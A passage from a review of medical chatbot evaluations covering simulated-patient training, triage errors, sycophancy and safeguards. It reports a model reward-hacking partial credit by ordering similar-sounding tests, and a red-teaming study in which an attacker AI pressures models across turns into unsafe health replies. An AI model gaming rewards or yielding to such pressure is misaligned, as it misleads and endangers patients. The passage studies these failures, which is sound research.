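A model trained on simulated patients may be less prepared for patients unlike them. AMIE's simulated patients answered truthfully, and in simulated tests AMIE had significant difficulty with patients who had low English literacy. Its training conversations were also supposed to end with a differential diagnosis and a plan, which Tu and colleagues concede may be unrealistic for some conditions, especially over text chat. Thousands of examples that end in a diagnosis may be poor training for a system that should sometimes stop and leave the decision to a clinician.

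ATPO's simulated patient answers only from a list of facts taken from the exam case. During training, the model asked a growing share of questions that this patient could answer. Cao and colleagues count this as better dialogue, which is partly right, but the model may also have learned what exam writers tend to include. In one of their examples, the model asks about imaging and is told that the chest X-ray shows "an absent thymic shadow", a phrase few parents would use. To check for overfitting, the team had a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, play the patient, and accuracy barely changed (63.9% against 64.1%). However, the new patient drew on the same kind of fact list, so the check tests how the model handles different wording better than it tests how the model handles a patient who is vague, frightened or wrong.

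Reinforcement learning can also teach a model shortcuts, and Hsu and colleagues found several by checking for them. When they gave partial credit for tests that resembled the right ones, the model learned to order similar-sounding tests that didn't help the diagnosis. When they gave partial credit for similar diagnoses, it settled on wrong diseases in the right organ system. Without a setting that preserves variety, it tended to order the same common tests for every patient.

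Further training can also weaken a model's general safeguards, such as refusing to help with an overdose, because it changes how the whole model responds. PulseMind freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, but those still affect every reply. Hsu and colleagues found a mild loss of this kind when training on a fixed format made the model slightly less likely to reflect and correct itself. Mixing in 10% free-form examples helped. Their evaluations, like those of ATPO and PulseMind, measure diagnosis, test ordering or reply quality, but don't test whether the general safeguards survived.

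### When the provider updates the model

A clinic that puts a scaffold around a provider's model avoids these risks but depends on the provider. If the provider replaces the model, the system's behaviour changes even if the clinic keeps the same prompts. The new model may be better on average but worse at something the clinic relies on. In KlinikeBench, GPT-6 Astra made slightly more correct diagnoses than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol but raised slightly fewer of the essential topics. These differences may be due to chance, but they show why a clinic can't assume that every behaviour improves with the main score.

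Small tests can miss a dangerous change. Suppose the old model fails to escalate 1% of urgent cases and the new one fails to escalate 3%. In a test of 100 urgent cases, the old model would make one such mistake on average. The new model would make one or none about 19% of the time, so the clinic could approve a model that misses three times as many emergencies. A clinic needs to use a larger set of urgent cases and to rerun them before every update.

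A clinic can avoid unexpected changes to a model by keeping an exact copy of it, whether or not the model has been tuned. This is possible with the models that MedAction, ATPO and PulseMind build on, because anyone can download their weights. If a clinic rents a tuned model, the provider can still change it. A clinic that keeps an old copy, however, misses later improvements.

### What has been compared like for like

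The fairest tests of dialogue training compare the trained model with the one it started from. ATPO does this for questioning a simulated patient, PulseMind for replying in consultations with images, and MedAction for ordering tests. The trained model did better in all three, so the training can improve performance. Comparisons with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro can help a buyer choose a model, but they don't isolate the effect of dialogue training because those models also differ in size, age and general training.

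None of the three compares dialogue training with a full scaffold on the same model. That comparison matters most to a clinic choosing between them, because the scaffold around Gemini 2.0 Flash also improved diagnosis without changing any weights. A proper test would run one current general-purpose model with neither addition, with each alone and with both. It should use the same patients for all four versions, including some who have no photograph to send and some who need an ambulance. It should also count missed emergencies and unsafe advice, which a score for correct diagnoses leaves out.

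## How patients change the model's answers

Dialogue training and scaffolds change how a model conducts a consultation, but the result also depends on the patient. Patients leave out facts, misread replies, insist on their own explanations and sometimes supply false information. A model that solves a complete written case can therefore fail when it talks with the same patient directly.

### The Oxford trial

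The most direct evidence comes from *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine* that tested whether chatbots help ordinary people decide what to do about a health problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including a common cold and a bleed on the brain, and revised each one until they agreed which of five levels of care was right, from self-care at home to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

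The team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and asked them to imagine themselves in a scenario, choose a level of care and name the medical conditions behind their choice. It randomly assigned participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to join a control group that could use whatever they normally would at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers between August and October 2024.

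People using a chatbot named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of answers and chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about equally well on the level of care but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which implies a success rate of about 48% at most. The paper's abstract describes the chatbot users as "no better than the control group" on both measures, which understates how much worse they did at naming conditions.

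The models did much better without the participants. Given the full text of the scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and the right level of care in 56.3%. The improvement was much larger for conditions than for the level of care, which the models often got wrong even on their own.

### Where the information was lost

Bean and colleagues also searched the chats for conditions that the models had mentioned along the way.

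| Model | Relevant condition, given the full scenario | Relevant condition mentioned in chats with participants | Right level of care, given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

On average, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of chats, some 26 percentage points below their score when given the full text. Participants then included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their answers, a further and larger drop of at least 34 points.

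Part of the second drop comes from the scoring, which counted an answer as correct if any condition in it was relevant and so favoured longer lists. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per chat, while participants listed only 1.33. But participants also chose little better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random. Of those suggestions, 34.0% were correct, compared with 38.7% of the conditions participants finally listed.

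To find out what went wrong, the researchers read 30 of the chats, one for each pairing of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message gave only part of the necessary information. Seven of these 16 people mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, and the other nine never did. Everyone had the full scenario on hand, including details that didn't matter, so these people didn't realise which facts the model needed.

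Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One seems to have deliberately withheld information to check the model's suggestions against it. Another explained a decision by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The models also made mistakes. In two chats, the model started with a correct answer and added wrong ones after the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it focused on a single term that wasn't central to the case, in one instance "Saudi Arabia". In one chat, the model recommended part of a US phone number and the Australian emergency line to a person in Britain.

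Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the wording of the most alarming pair of chats, which involved the bleed on the brain. Both people described a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who wrote "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who wrote "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. A doctor who heard "terrible" would want to know how suddenly the headache started and how bad it was compared with earlier ones. One pair of chats can't prove that the adjective made the difference, because a chatbot can give different answers even to identical messages, but either explanation is bad for the patient.

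Bean and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real people. Their scores also did not predict in which scenarios real people would struggle to identify a condition. A simulated patient that reads replies carefully and chooses sensibly from them will almost entirely hide the second loss.

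### Newer models and the same people

One objection to the trial is that it tested old models. CNA's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* reports that, according to an OpenAI spokesperson, the company has phased out the tested model and its current ones answer health questions significantly better. The spokesperson cited internal data on hallucinations and on errors in potentially urgent situations.

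This is a fair objection to using the trial's percentages to describe chatbots in late 2026, but it is more convincing for the first loss than for the second. The best recent models in KlinikeBench raised far more of the essential topics than GPT-4o-mini did, so they would probably extract more of the missing facts from a participant. But a model's error rate doesn't show what people do after reading a correct reply. Bean and colleagues concede that newer models will probably score higher on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit.

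CNA also reported an objection from Ethan Goh of Stanford University, who said that the participants were asking about invented illnesses and that people may behave differently when the illness is their own. Real patients might do better than the participants, because they can answer questions the scenario's writers didn't anticipate and have a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. They might also do worse, because they may be in pain or frightened. According to Newsmax, the Oxford team plans a similar study in other countries and languages, and over time, which should show whether the gap closes as models change.

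### Yielding to a challenge

Other patients tell the model everything and then dispute its answer. The model may respond with sycophancy, which means yielding to the user's wishes or claims against the evidence. Changing a diagnosis because the patient mentions a new symptom is appropriate, but changing it because the patient keeps repeating that it can't possibly be cancer is sycophantic.

Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, built MedQA-Followup to test this, using MedQA exam questions. In some runs, the question contained a misleading hint. In others, the model first answered the plain question and then received a challenge. The challenge could be a neutral request to check the answer, a claim that someone else favoured a particular wrong option, or a short passage of background text. GPT-4.1 wrote these passages to support the second most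 likely option while staying medically accurate. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for passages presented as information the user had found.

| Model | No challenge | Wrong option suggested at the start | Neutral request to check | Wrong option suggested later | Misleading passage later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 92.5 | 92.1 | 92.0 | 89.5 | 47.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 89.3 | 84.6 | 48.6 | 13.5 |
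| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.5 | 89.6 | 89.9 | 87.0 | 32.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 84.7 | 78.8 | 84.4 | 69.1 | 27.6 |
| MedGemma 4B | 64.2 | 53.1 | 64.1 | 54.2 | 24.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 13.5%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, so the passages must have steered it towards particular wrong options. The passages contained general medical knowledge and no new facts about the patient, so they gave the model no good reason to change a correct answer.

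Manczak and colleagues conclude that models withstand a misleading start much better than a later challenge. Their figures support this less generally than the paper's title suggests. The misleading passages, which did the most damage, appeared only as later challenges, so the experiment doesn't show how much damage they would have done at the start. Suggestions of a wrong option appeared at both points, although in different words. The later suggestion hurt Claude Sonnet 4 much more than the early one, and MedGemma 27B moderately more. The two GPT models lost less than three points more with the later suggestion, and MedGemma 4B did slightly better with it. The kind of challenge seems to matter at least as much as its timing.

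Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell to 69.6% even when the follow-up contained no hint and only asked the model to remove assumptions that went beyond the question. The user had claimed nothing, so this wasn't sycophancy in the strict sense, but a patient who innocently asks "are you sure?" could have the same effect.

These are 2025 models. The general-purpose ones were told that they were advising physicians, so the challenges resemble a disagreement between colleagues more than one with a patient. An exam question also requires the model to choose an answer, whereas in a conversation it could reply that the passage is true but doesn't fit this case.

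A patient can also keep pressing after the model refuses a request. In *MultiTurnPSB*, Sheoran and Hao (2026) took 466 unsafe or risky health questions and had another AI model follow each with three messages that pressured the tested model, adapting to its replies. The share of unsafe replies from GPT-4.1-mini rose from 35% at the first message to 79% at the fourth, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's fell from 32% to 4%. The two models showed no statistically significant difference at the first message, so a test that stopped there would have rated them equally safe.

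The follow-up messages came from a model instructed to obtain harmful information. Few patients are that determined or skilled, so the rates are best read as results of a stress test. About a third of the replies were rated unsafe before any pressure began, partly because a reply counts as unsafe if it names a diagnosis that the system should withhold.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's result also shows that persistence doesn't always weaken a model's resistance. In 38.8% of its fourth replies, it explicitly pointed out that the user was trying to manipulate it. A model that does this might also treat a frightened patient's persistence as manipulation, but the experiment couldn't test this because it included no such patients.

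### Contradictions, false beliefs and refusals

Ordinary consultations contain milder difficulties. Li, Jie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Idealized Patients*, collected 692 examples of these from English and Chinese medical dialogues, some real and some role-played, for a benchmark called CPB-Bench. Each dialogue stops after the patient says something a doctor shouldn't ignore, and the tested model writes the next reply. GPT-4o flagged possible failures and human reviewers confirmed them. The table gives the total confirmed failures across all eleven models.

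| What the patient does | What counts as a failure | Dialogues | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts themselves | Using the information without resolving the contradiction | 91 | 100 | 10.0% |
| States something false | Accepting the claim | 65 | 25 | 3.5% |
| Diagnoses themselves | Adopting the diagnosis without checking it | 275 | 40 | 1.3% |
| Resists care | Giving in without exploring the refusal | 261 | 24 | 0.8% |

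Dialogues with contradictions made up 13% of the total and more than half of the failures. In one, a parent says they have added a little millet porridge to a baby's diet, then says they haven't added any new foods. A model that carries on from either statement has failed to notice that it needs to ask, or has noticed and guessed. This differs from sycophancy, in which a model yields to the user's wishes, and it was the bigger problem in these dialogues.

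The models differed widely. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, failed 68 times, compared with 22 for GPT-4, 10 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 2 for GPT-5. These rates are far lower than the losses in MedQA-Followup, probably in part because the patients weren't trying to mislead anyone. They may also be too low, since reviewers saw only the failures that GPT-4o flagged.

When Li and colleagues had an AI patient continue each of the 189 failed conversations, the models corrected themselves in only 4. Once a model has accepted a patient's false belief, the patient has no reason to bring it up again.

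The team also edited real dialogues to make them harder. In one set, patients reported abnormal measurements as if nothing were wrong. The team based these cases on a real patient who said his diabetes was under control with a blood sugar of 800, several times the normal level. Of 50 such cases, GPT-4 failed to challenge 31 and GPT-4o-mini 30, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 9 and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 2. When they failed, GPT-4 mostly told the patient the value was fine, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 more often moved on without mentioning it, which a patient could easily take as agreement.

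In another set, parents contradicted themselves about whether a child had a symptom. When the parent first denied the symptom and then reported it, the models that failed usually assumed the child had it (175 of 247 failures). When the parent first reported it and then denied it, they assumed this in only 80 of 250 failures, and more often ignored the contradiction. The second order is more dangerous because one careless denial can lead the model to disregard a real symptom.

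### Mixing up patients

People often ask a chatbot about more than one person. A mother might describe her own cough, her son's fever and her father's heart medicine, then ask, "How should he be treated?" The model has to identify who "he" is and use only the information about that person.

*MedMT-Bench* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, March 2026) includes this problem in a test of long medical conversations. The test has 400 cases, which average 22 rounds and run to a maximum of 52. An AI system drafted the conversations and medical professionals edited them. In the paper's example, a user asks about the symptoms of several patients, and the model answers the last question with information about the wrong patient.

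The best of 17 models, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting, passed 59.75% of all cases. On the 152 cases that test memory and understanding of a long conversation, it passed 63.2%, followed by Claude 4 Opus at 59.2%, while GPT-4o passed 33.6%. Those cases cover other problems besides confusing one patient with another, so it is unclear what share of the errors comes from that confusion. The scores are also not error rates for everyday use, because the team deliberately kept questions that several models had failed.

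Conversation length itself seems to affect performance. In MedMT-Bench, the models' average performance on contradictions, multiple diseases and recall of details fell as conversations grew from 10 to 35 rounds. In one case, the patient reports diarrhoea seven or eight times a day early on and three or four times a day much later. The model should ask whether the patient has improved or misremembered. No leading model passed more than about half of the 98 cases that called for this kind of clarification. GPT-5 rarely missed a contradiction in CPB-Bench, where the conflicting statements were often next to each other. The distance between the statements may explain the difference, but so may MedMT-Bench's selection of hard questions.

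### Remedies and needless corrections

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. Li and colleagues tested four prompts on CPB-Bench and on 352 ordinary dialogues in which the patient had said nothing that needed correcting. In each cell below, the first number is failures in the 692 difficult dialogues and the second is needless corrections in the ordinary ones. GPT-4o did all the scoring here, so the starting figures differ slightly from those the reviewers confirmed.

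| Added instruction | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 / 1 | 14 / 0 | 19 / 2 | 10 / 0 |
| Reason step by step | 5 / 3 | 18 / 4 | 15 / 4 | 10 / 2 |
| Avoid the four known failures | 1 / 6 | 5 / 23 | 3 / 25 | 2 / 58 |
| Assess the patient's statement first | 11 / 8 | 8 / 17 | 6 / 15 | 7 / 39 |
| Draft a reply, then review it | 6 / 2 | 13 / 11 | 11 / 22 | 12 / 16 |

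Naming the failures in advance worked best for all four models, but it covers only mistakes the builder foresaw. It also led the models to correct patients who were right. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human reviewers only about 78% of the time, so the small changes for GPT-5 may be noise, but the increases for the other three models are too large to dismiss.

How bad this tradeoff is depends on how often patients say something difficult. If one statement in ten is difficult, then over 1,000 statements the instruction to avoid the known failures would prevent about 1.3 failures by Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the 100 difficult ones. It would also cause about 59 needless corrections among the other 900, or roughly 45 for each failure avoided. If accepting a false claim is 50 times as harmful as correcting a true one, the instruction does only slightly more good than harm. This calculation leaves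 out that patients who are wrongly corrected a few times may stop volunteering information.

Filters have a similar drawback. Sheoran and Hao had a second model screen each message and attach a warning to those that looked risky, which cut GPT-4.1-mini's unsafe replies at the fourth message from 79% to 27%. But the filter also wrongly flagged 45 of 100 harmless questions, compared with 16 when Claude Sonnet did the screening. These questions were designed to look dangerous, so the rate for ordinary patients should be lower, and a flag only makes the model more careful.

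A system could instead restate the facts and ask the patient to correct them. It would not have to judge whether the patient is wrong, and the mother in the earlier example could say whether "he" is her son or her father. The evidence for this approach is indirect. GPT-4 did slightly better in CRAFT-MD when it worked from a summary of the conversation, but no patient checked that summary. Restating also has risks, because a patient who skims may approve a summary with a mistake in it, and a false claim may look confirmed once the system has repeated it.

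Keeping a separate record for each person would stop the son's fever from affecting the father's treatment. Within a record, the system could also store a measured blood sugar separately from the patient's opinion that it is under control, so that the opinion can't overwrite the measurement. Multimodal AMIE already keeps such a record for a single patient, though its thyroid case shows that the record can be wrong.

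None of this helps the people in the Oxford trial who received a good suggestion and didn't use it. For them, the system could end with one plain instruction on where to go and how soon, instead of leaving them to choose from a list of conditions. Bean and colleagues didn't test such an ending. If every participant had followed the level of care that the model chose from the full scenario, at most about 56% would have been right, instead of about 43%, and the other 44% would have followed wrong advice.

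## Recognising urgency and sending patients to care

Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, such as an appointment tomorrow for someone who should be in an emergency department tonight. Over-triage means advising more urgent care than the patient needs. Over-triage wastes time and money and crowds emergency departments, but under-triage can lead to a death. A single figure for how often the advice is right, like those from the Oxford trial, doesn't show how many of the errors were of each kind.

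*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 models on 123 cases in which the patient discloses facts in up to three stages. At each stage, the model wrote an open-ended reply, and GPT-5.5 sorted it into one of four actions: asking for more information, self-care or monitoring, non-urgent care, or urgent care. The table covers four of the models, which also received a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented.

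| Model | Right action | Urgent cases missed | Other cases sent to urgent care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 63.9% | 23.5% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 62.1% | 13.7% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 56.1% | 9.8% | 16.5% |
| Gemini Pro | 46.1% | 37.3% | 6.0% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the right action more often than any other model, but it missed 12 of the 51 urgent cases, while GPT-5.5 missed 5. The short instruction raised Haiku's accuracy from 52.0% to 63.9% but also raised its missed urgent cases from 8 to 12, which a developer measuring only accuracy would not have seen.

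The mix of cases also affects accuracy scores. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* reports 89% accuracy, but half of its 50 cases needed an emergency department, so a system that sent everyone there would have scored 50%. Under-triage rates depend on which cases are included. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used respiratory questions, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases but 8% of the high-risk ones, while Grok 4.1 under-triaged 13.3% of all cases and 22% of the high-risk ones.

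### Why escalation is a separate duty

A model can usually leave deferral until the end of the conversation, but it can't wait that long to escalate. It has to act when it suspects a dangerous condition, usually before it has a diagnosis, because the threshold for referral can be as low as a few percent probability.

A system can leave diagnosis to a doctor and still fail to send a patient to care quickly enough. Suppose someone with type 1 diabetes is very thirsty and has started to feel sick. This could be diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin. If the system replies that only a doctor can diagnose this and that the patient should book an appointment for tomorrow, it correctly defers the diagnosis but understates the urgency. A disclaimer such as OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment" (Healthcare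 Brew, 2026) also gives users no indication of how soon to get help.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health feature, on 7 January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began testing it two days later for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 scenarios, each in two versions, one with only symptoms and history and one that added findings such as blood results. They also varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether the patient mentioned someone else's opinion of the symptoms. The test produced 960 replies.

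Three physicians used clinical guidelines to set the right level of care and agreed closely with one another. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels: monitoring at home, a doctor within weeks, a doctor within 24–48 hours, or the emergency department now. Half of the cases had a single right level, and ChatGPT Health chose it about two-thirds of the time. It under-triaged in 33 of 64 replies to emergencies (51.6%), always recommending a doctor within 24–48 hours. It over-triaged in 83 of 128 replies to complaints that needed only home monitoring (64.8%), mostly by one level and never to the emergency department.

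The emergencies covered only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 misses. The model's explanations identified a raised carbon dioxide level as a warning sign, but then discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences. In another 128 replies about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the model missed no emergencies. It seems to have recognised textbook emergencies but done worse when the danger lay in how a condition was progressing.

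According to NDTV, OpenAI replied that the test didn't reflect how people typically use the product and that it continually updates the model. The test ran on a version of GPT-5-mini, so the percentages don't describe OpenAI's current models.

### How much the test format explains

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave the most detailed reply in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They object that the original prompt forced the model to pick a letter and told it to "still choose" even if it would normally ask clarifying questions. To measure the effect of the format, they gave the same 60 cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The table shows how many responses recommended the emergency department in the four emergency cases. Two AI judges scored the free responses, and the table gives both counts where they disagreed.

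| Emergency case | Original prompt, forced letter | Patient's own style, free reply | Patient's own style, forced letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoacidosis, with blood results | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 12 of 12 | 3 or 6 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with findings | 12 of 12 | 7 or 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 4 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 2 of 12 |
| Under-triage rate | 17% | 50% | 21% |

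When the models answered the original wording freely, the rate was 35%. In every miss among these replies, the judges scored the advice as care within 24–48 hours. For ketoacidosis without blood results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones now, get seen today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. Hua and colleagues would have counted same-day care as urgent, so part of the 50% comes from the choice of scale.

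However, forcing models to answer with a letter doesn't always change the results in the same direction. It reduced the misses in the table, but in another experiment by Fraile Navarro and colleagues, with a differently written asthma case, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 forced answers and all 25 free ones. Neither team tested ChatGPT Health with free replies, so the forced letter may have raised or lowered its score. The 17% and 52% aren't directly comparable either, because the six models were tested only on the plainest variant of each case. ChatGPT Health got one of those four variants wrong.

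The reference standard explains more of the under-triage. The three physicians in the original study thought the emergency department was the only defensible answer for the asthma patient, but a physician who audited the replies for Fraile Navarro and colleagues disagreed. If care within 24–48 hours is acceptable for asthma, ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate falls from 52% to 8% (5 of 64). The remaining five misses are harder to excuse, because all came from the version of the ketoacidosis case that included the blood results.

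Nobody has measured how much the ban on questions mattered. In the free replies, 37% asked the patient something and 60% made escalation depend on information the model didn't have, but no patient answered. The ban may have increased over-triage, which occurred in 61 of 64 replies when ChatGPT Health had only symptoms and in 22 of 64 when it also had findings. But some of those findings, such as a negative throat swab, are ones few patients could supply in a chat.

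The models Hua and colleagues tested were allowed to reply with a question, but even with the short instruction, they did so in only 33.5% of the situations that called for one. The study's reference standard is weaker than the physicians' standard, because GPT-5.5 drafted the labels from real medical exchanges, and a public health doctoral candidate and a medical trainee reviewed the doubtful ones.

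The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies at home, but it is better evidence that the January version could misjudge a worsening illness. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) was a broader but less demanding test. It also required chatbots to answer with a letter and did not let them ask questions, but it gave them every necessary fact in one message. The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), assigning all 23 to the 24–48 hour category. They rated their confidence as high each time, so a warning triggered by low confidence would have caught none of these errors.

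### Hard cases

A patient may mention a red flag in passing, late in a conversation about something else. Mittal, Mundhra and colleagues (2026) simulated this in *SIM-UT* with three WhatsApp health services in Kenya, South Africa and India. In one Kenyan scenario, a user 30 weeks pregnant tells a diabetes and lifestyle coach that she has a headache and blurred vision, which can be signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The model should stop coaching and send her to urgent care at once.

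The models usually recognised such emergencies but withdrew their advice to seek care when the user played down the symptoms. One agreed that bleeding at 18 weeks of pregnancy was "usually not a problem" if it was light and had stopped. At first, the Kenyan service kept to its advice in only 2 of 9 scenarios in which the user played down the symptoms. A system should withdraw advice to seek care only if the patient supplies a fact that would have changed that advice at the start, or a clinician has assessed them. It should not withdraw the advice because a patient says "It's only a tiny amount".

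A patient who shares a photograph of a possible melanoma and gives a reassuring history needs an examination soon, but sending them to an emergency department would be over-triage. None of these evaluations tests this case, but an example with invented numbers shows how to approach it. Suppose the photograph suggests a 10% chance of melanoma, and the patient says that the mole hasn't changed in years. If 30% of people with melanoma and 80% of people with a harmless mole would say so, the chance falls only to 4%, which is still above the referral threshold in the earlier example. The model should therefore firmly tell the patient to have the mole examined by a specific date in the near future, whether or not it changes.

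Reassurance from other people can also shift a model's advice. In the ChatGPT Health test, the share of borderline cases in which the advice changed rose from 3.3% to 13.3% when a friend's or relative's opinion was added. The paper's abstract says that most shifts were towards less urgent care, but the count was 21 of 40, and some of the opinions were false alarms. The result is stronger evidence that such remarks influence the model than that they lead it to recommend less urgent care.

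Mentioning obstacles to reaching care, such as cost, transport or work, had no significant effect on ChatGPT Health's advice, although the test was too small to rule out an effect. Mittal and colleagues, however, found cases where models' replies accepted a reason for delaying care. In one, the reply agreed that a mother could wait until morning because it was late, although her child, who had an ear infection, had just developed a bad headache and sensitivity to light, possible signs of meningitis.

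A patient who faces an obstacle to getting care still needs it just as soon, so the model should repeat how urgent the problem is and then help with the obstacle. After it was changed, the Kenyan service told the woman with bleeding not to wait for her partner to come home and suggested asking a neighbour, a relative or a taxi driver for help. If there really is no way to reach care, the model should say what the patient can safely do meanwhile instead of just repeating "go to hospital". It should also name the signs that would justify trying again to get help, and make clear that this advice doesn't replace treatment.

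Thoughts of suicide may also come up while a patient is talking about something else, such as back pain. The model should pause its questions about the pain, give a crisis contact in its next reply, and ask directly whether the patient is thinking of suicide and is safe now. If the danger is immediate, it should direct them to emergency services.

ChatGPT Health has a banner that links to a suicide crisis line, and irrelevant medical details seemed to affect whether it appeared. One simulated patient said he had thought about taking a lot of pills. The banner appeared in all 16 replies when he gave only his symptoms and history, but in none of 16 when he also reported normal blood tests. ChatGPT Health always advised him to see a doctor within 24–48 hours, which the physicians considered acceptable, but without the banner he had no prominent link to immediate help. Across all the suicide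 scenarios, the banner appeared for only 4 of 14 case versions.

Even when mental health is the main subject, chatbot replies can leave out important steps. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, 40% of ChatGPT's crisis replies contained every required element, compared with 27% of Gemini's and 13% of those from Doubao, a Chinese chatbot.

### Safeguards and their evidence

A system can screen for red flags before it invites the patient to talk freely, and a guarded intake can make those questions compulsory. None of these studies compares a system with and without such a screen. The ChatGPT Health results suggest that the screen should ask about progression, such as whether the patient's inhaler has stopped working, to target the cases the model missed. A list of textbook signs would have added little, because the model already caught those emergencies. An opening screen can't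 catch a red flag that comes up later, so the system also has to check every new message.

A separate monitor can check for danger while the main model is running. In the Boston clinic study, Brodeur and colleagues told the supervising physicians to stop a chat if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if the patient was severely distressed or asked to stop, or if the model gave potentially harmful advice. No physician had to stop a chat, but clinic staff had already excluded emergencies, so the study hardly tested this safeguard.

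Automated monitors are cheaper, but there is little evidence for them. In *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot*, which covers a Parkinson's disease service, a second AI model checked every conversation afterwards and flagged some for human experts. Such checks can improve the service but come too late for a patient in danger. Live alerts can also fail, as ChatGPT Health's erratic banner shows. Mittal and colleagues recommend a rule-based detector, independent of the model, for the most dangerous red flags, but their own detector was still in development.

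Fixed emergency wording prevents the instruction to seek care from getting lost in a long reply. Hua and colleagues reproduce a ChatGPT-5.5 answer to a dizzy user that mixes self-care advice, a long list of reasons to call an ambulance, possible causes and, at the end, the questions it needed to ask. A fixed message would state where to go, how soon and which local number to call. None of these studies tests whether patients act on a fixed message more often.

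Wording also can't help if the software around the model mishandles an emergency. In the Kenyan service, a model escalated a concern about high blood pressure after childbirth, but the program closed the session when the user replied politely. In another case, a user wrote that voices were telling her to harm her baby, but her message went to a menu instead of the model or a person. The developers stopped the program from closing a chat with an unresolved emergency and sent such cases to a human operator.

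After these and other changes, the Kenyan service kept to its advice in every scenario in which users minimised their symptoms. This is encouraging, but the company behind the simulation tool led the study, and the same Claude model played the users and scored the conversations. The changes were also introduced alongside new prompts, so their separate effects are unknown. In South Africa, the revised service still gave inadequate advice for the child with possible meningitis. It refused seven times to say that waiting until morning was safe, but never recommended anything more urgent than "clinic or pharmacy soon".

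The last safeguard is to check that the patient has understood. The system in the Boston study did this in its closing phase, but Brodeur and colleagues didn't test its effect. Correct advice may often not be enough. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study by Judson and colleagues in which 53% of the patients that a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have misunderstood, while others may have found care elsewhere or decided against going. Any of these patients might reply "thanks" to the advice. After giving the instruction, the model can check better by asking where they are going, when they will leave and how they will get there.

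## Leaving diagnosis and treatment to a clinician

Most people who need a clinician need a diagnosis and treatment rather than emergency care. Developers often say that their model leaves decisions about diagnosis and treatment to a professional. This "deferral" can mean at least five different things, some of which protect the patient much better than others.

In an invented case, a woman started lamotrigine, a medicine for epilepsy, two weeks ago and now has a spotty red rash on her chest. She has no fever, blisters or sores in her mouth. Most rashes from this medicine are mild, but a few are the start of a dangerous skin reaction, and stopping the tablets suddenly can cause seizures. Her next tablet is due tonight, and she asks a chat system whether to take it.

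| Kind of deferral | What the system writes | Where this leaves her |
|---|---|---|
| Disclaimer | "This is a mild drug rash. Keep taking the tablets. I'm an AI, not a doctor." | She has a diagnosis and an instruction that nobody has checked. |
| Advice to see a doctor | "This is a mild drug rash, but see your doctor about it." | She has an unchecked diagnosis and an appointment to arrange, and doesn't know how soon to go. |
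| Tentative wording | "This may be a mild drug rash, so it's probably fine to keep taking the tablets." | She has the same unchecked advice in a softer tone. |
| Withholding individualized advice | "I can't say what the rash is or whether you should take the tablet." | She has no wrong advice, but no answer either. |
| Handover for approval | "The duty doctor has your answers and will message you by six." | She gets an answer that a doctor has approved, if the doctor replies in time. |

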